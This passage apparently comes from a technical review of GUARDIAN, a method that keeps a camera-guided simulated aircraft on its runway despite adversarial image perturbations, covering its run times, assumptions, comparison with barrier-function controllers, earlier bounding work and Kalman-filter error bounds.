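The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimated its sideways position and heading from camera images, and the aircraft had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. An attack with $\epsilon=0.021$ steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on the runway with GUARDIAN.

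At one point, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the software commanded a maximum right turn. The researchers also generated 100,000 random paths consistent with the bounds, and all stayed on the runway.

Each step took 32 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor, within the 100 milliseconds available, but the images were only 8 by 16 pixels. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 7,200 times as many values and needs a much larger network. CROWN's running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, so the researchers expect this part to improve as verification methods do.

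The table of safe states is a more basic limit because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the table needs a million entries for the aircraft's three variables and would need a trillion for six. Each step still took just 4.2 milliseconds for a simulated robot with four variables, but only because the robot's motion separated into two independent parts and its network was smaller.

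#### When the guarantee holds

The proof requires a single control input, an accurate model of the machine's motion, and correct limits on the attack and the network's ordinary error. The researchers propose determining the ordinary error by calibration after training. If the machine later enters surroundings where the network is less accurate, the true state may lie outside the calculated range. The guarantee also does not cover a visible patch that changes pixels by more than $\epsilon$.

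One of the proof's two further assumptions is that near the edge of the safe region, the same direction of control is safe for all nearby states. This is usually true on a runway, since an aircraft near the left edge should turn right whatever its exact position. The assumption would fail for a car driving straight at a post, because the car should steer left if it is slightly left of the post and right if it is slightly right of it.

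The other assumption is that the range of possible states is small enough for one turn direction to be safe for all of them. If the aircraft could be near either edge, no turn would be safe in both cases. Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the software has to check this one at every step because the range depends on the image. If the check fails, the guarantee no longer applies.

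#### Earlier safety controllers

*GUARDIAN* also compares the method with three controllers based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a command can move a machine toward the edge of its safe region. All three allow for errors in the state estimate, but they were not designed for adversarial attacks.

The test used a machine with one state variable and a sensor that was much less informative near the state's lower limit. A measurement error of 0.1 could shift the estimate by about 0.4 there, but by only 0.02 near the upper limit. The robust barrier function (R-CBF) assumed the largest error everywhere, so it kept the machine unnecessarily far from the upper limit. An adaptive version, R-CBF-QP, was less cautious but let the machine cross the lower limit. The measurement-robust version (MR-CBF) used the same state bounds as GUARDIAN and kept the machine safe, but was more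 cautious. With the measurement error doubled, MR-CBF could no longer find a valid command in some steps.

GUARDIAN stayed safe in both tests and came closer to the upper limit. The tests usefully compare how the methods handle uneven uncertainty, but they used a machine with one variable, so they give little evidence of how the methods would perform on a car or a drone.

*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier combined bounds on a network's output with a calculation of where the machine could go next. Its method checks whether the machine is certain to remain safe for a given number of steps, but does not change an unsafe command. It also assumes that the network makes no errors on unaltered images, while GUARDIAN includes a separate allowance for them.

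Wang and colleagues tested the two halves on different problems because they lacked a suitable example and their method was too slow. For the network, they used small classifiers that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One classifier's output ranged from −0.09 to 1.19. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the error bound on that output averaged about ±0.1 and reached nearly ±0.3 in the worst case. The researchers suspect that the bounds were much wider than the real errors, which would make a controller overcautious.

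For control, the researchers studied an electric motor whose speed and current had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Both started at an estimated 0.45. With an estimation error of up to 0.05, the method proved three of four controllers safe for the next 15 steps. It could not prove the fourth safe, although that controller was stable in the usual sense. The researchers tested one controller further, with an error of up to 0.1, and the method could not prove it safe for any number of steps. No controller could have passed that test, because the true starting value could already be 0.55, outside the safe range.

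#### Bounds for a tracker with a Kalman filter

Neither *GUARDIAN* nor Wang and colleagues tested a detector followed by a Kalman filter. For the filter itself, the bound is simple to calculate. If every detection is wrong by at most $b$, the error recursion gives

$$|\mathbf e_k|\le b\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big|\big((I-KH)F\big)^jK\big|$$

where the bars around a vector mean the size of each component. In the worked example, the sum is 1.24 for position and 0.73 for speed. If a verifier proved that no permitted perturbation could move a box by more than 10 pixels, the attack could add at most 12.4 pixels to the position error and 7.3 pixels per frame to the speed error.

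A controller could use these limits the way GUARDIAN uses its range of possible states. As with the robust filters, the verifier would have to rule out missing and mismatched detections.
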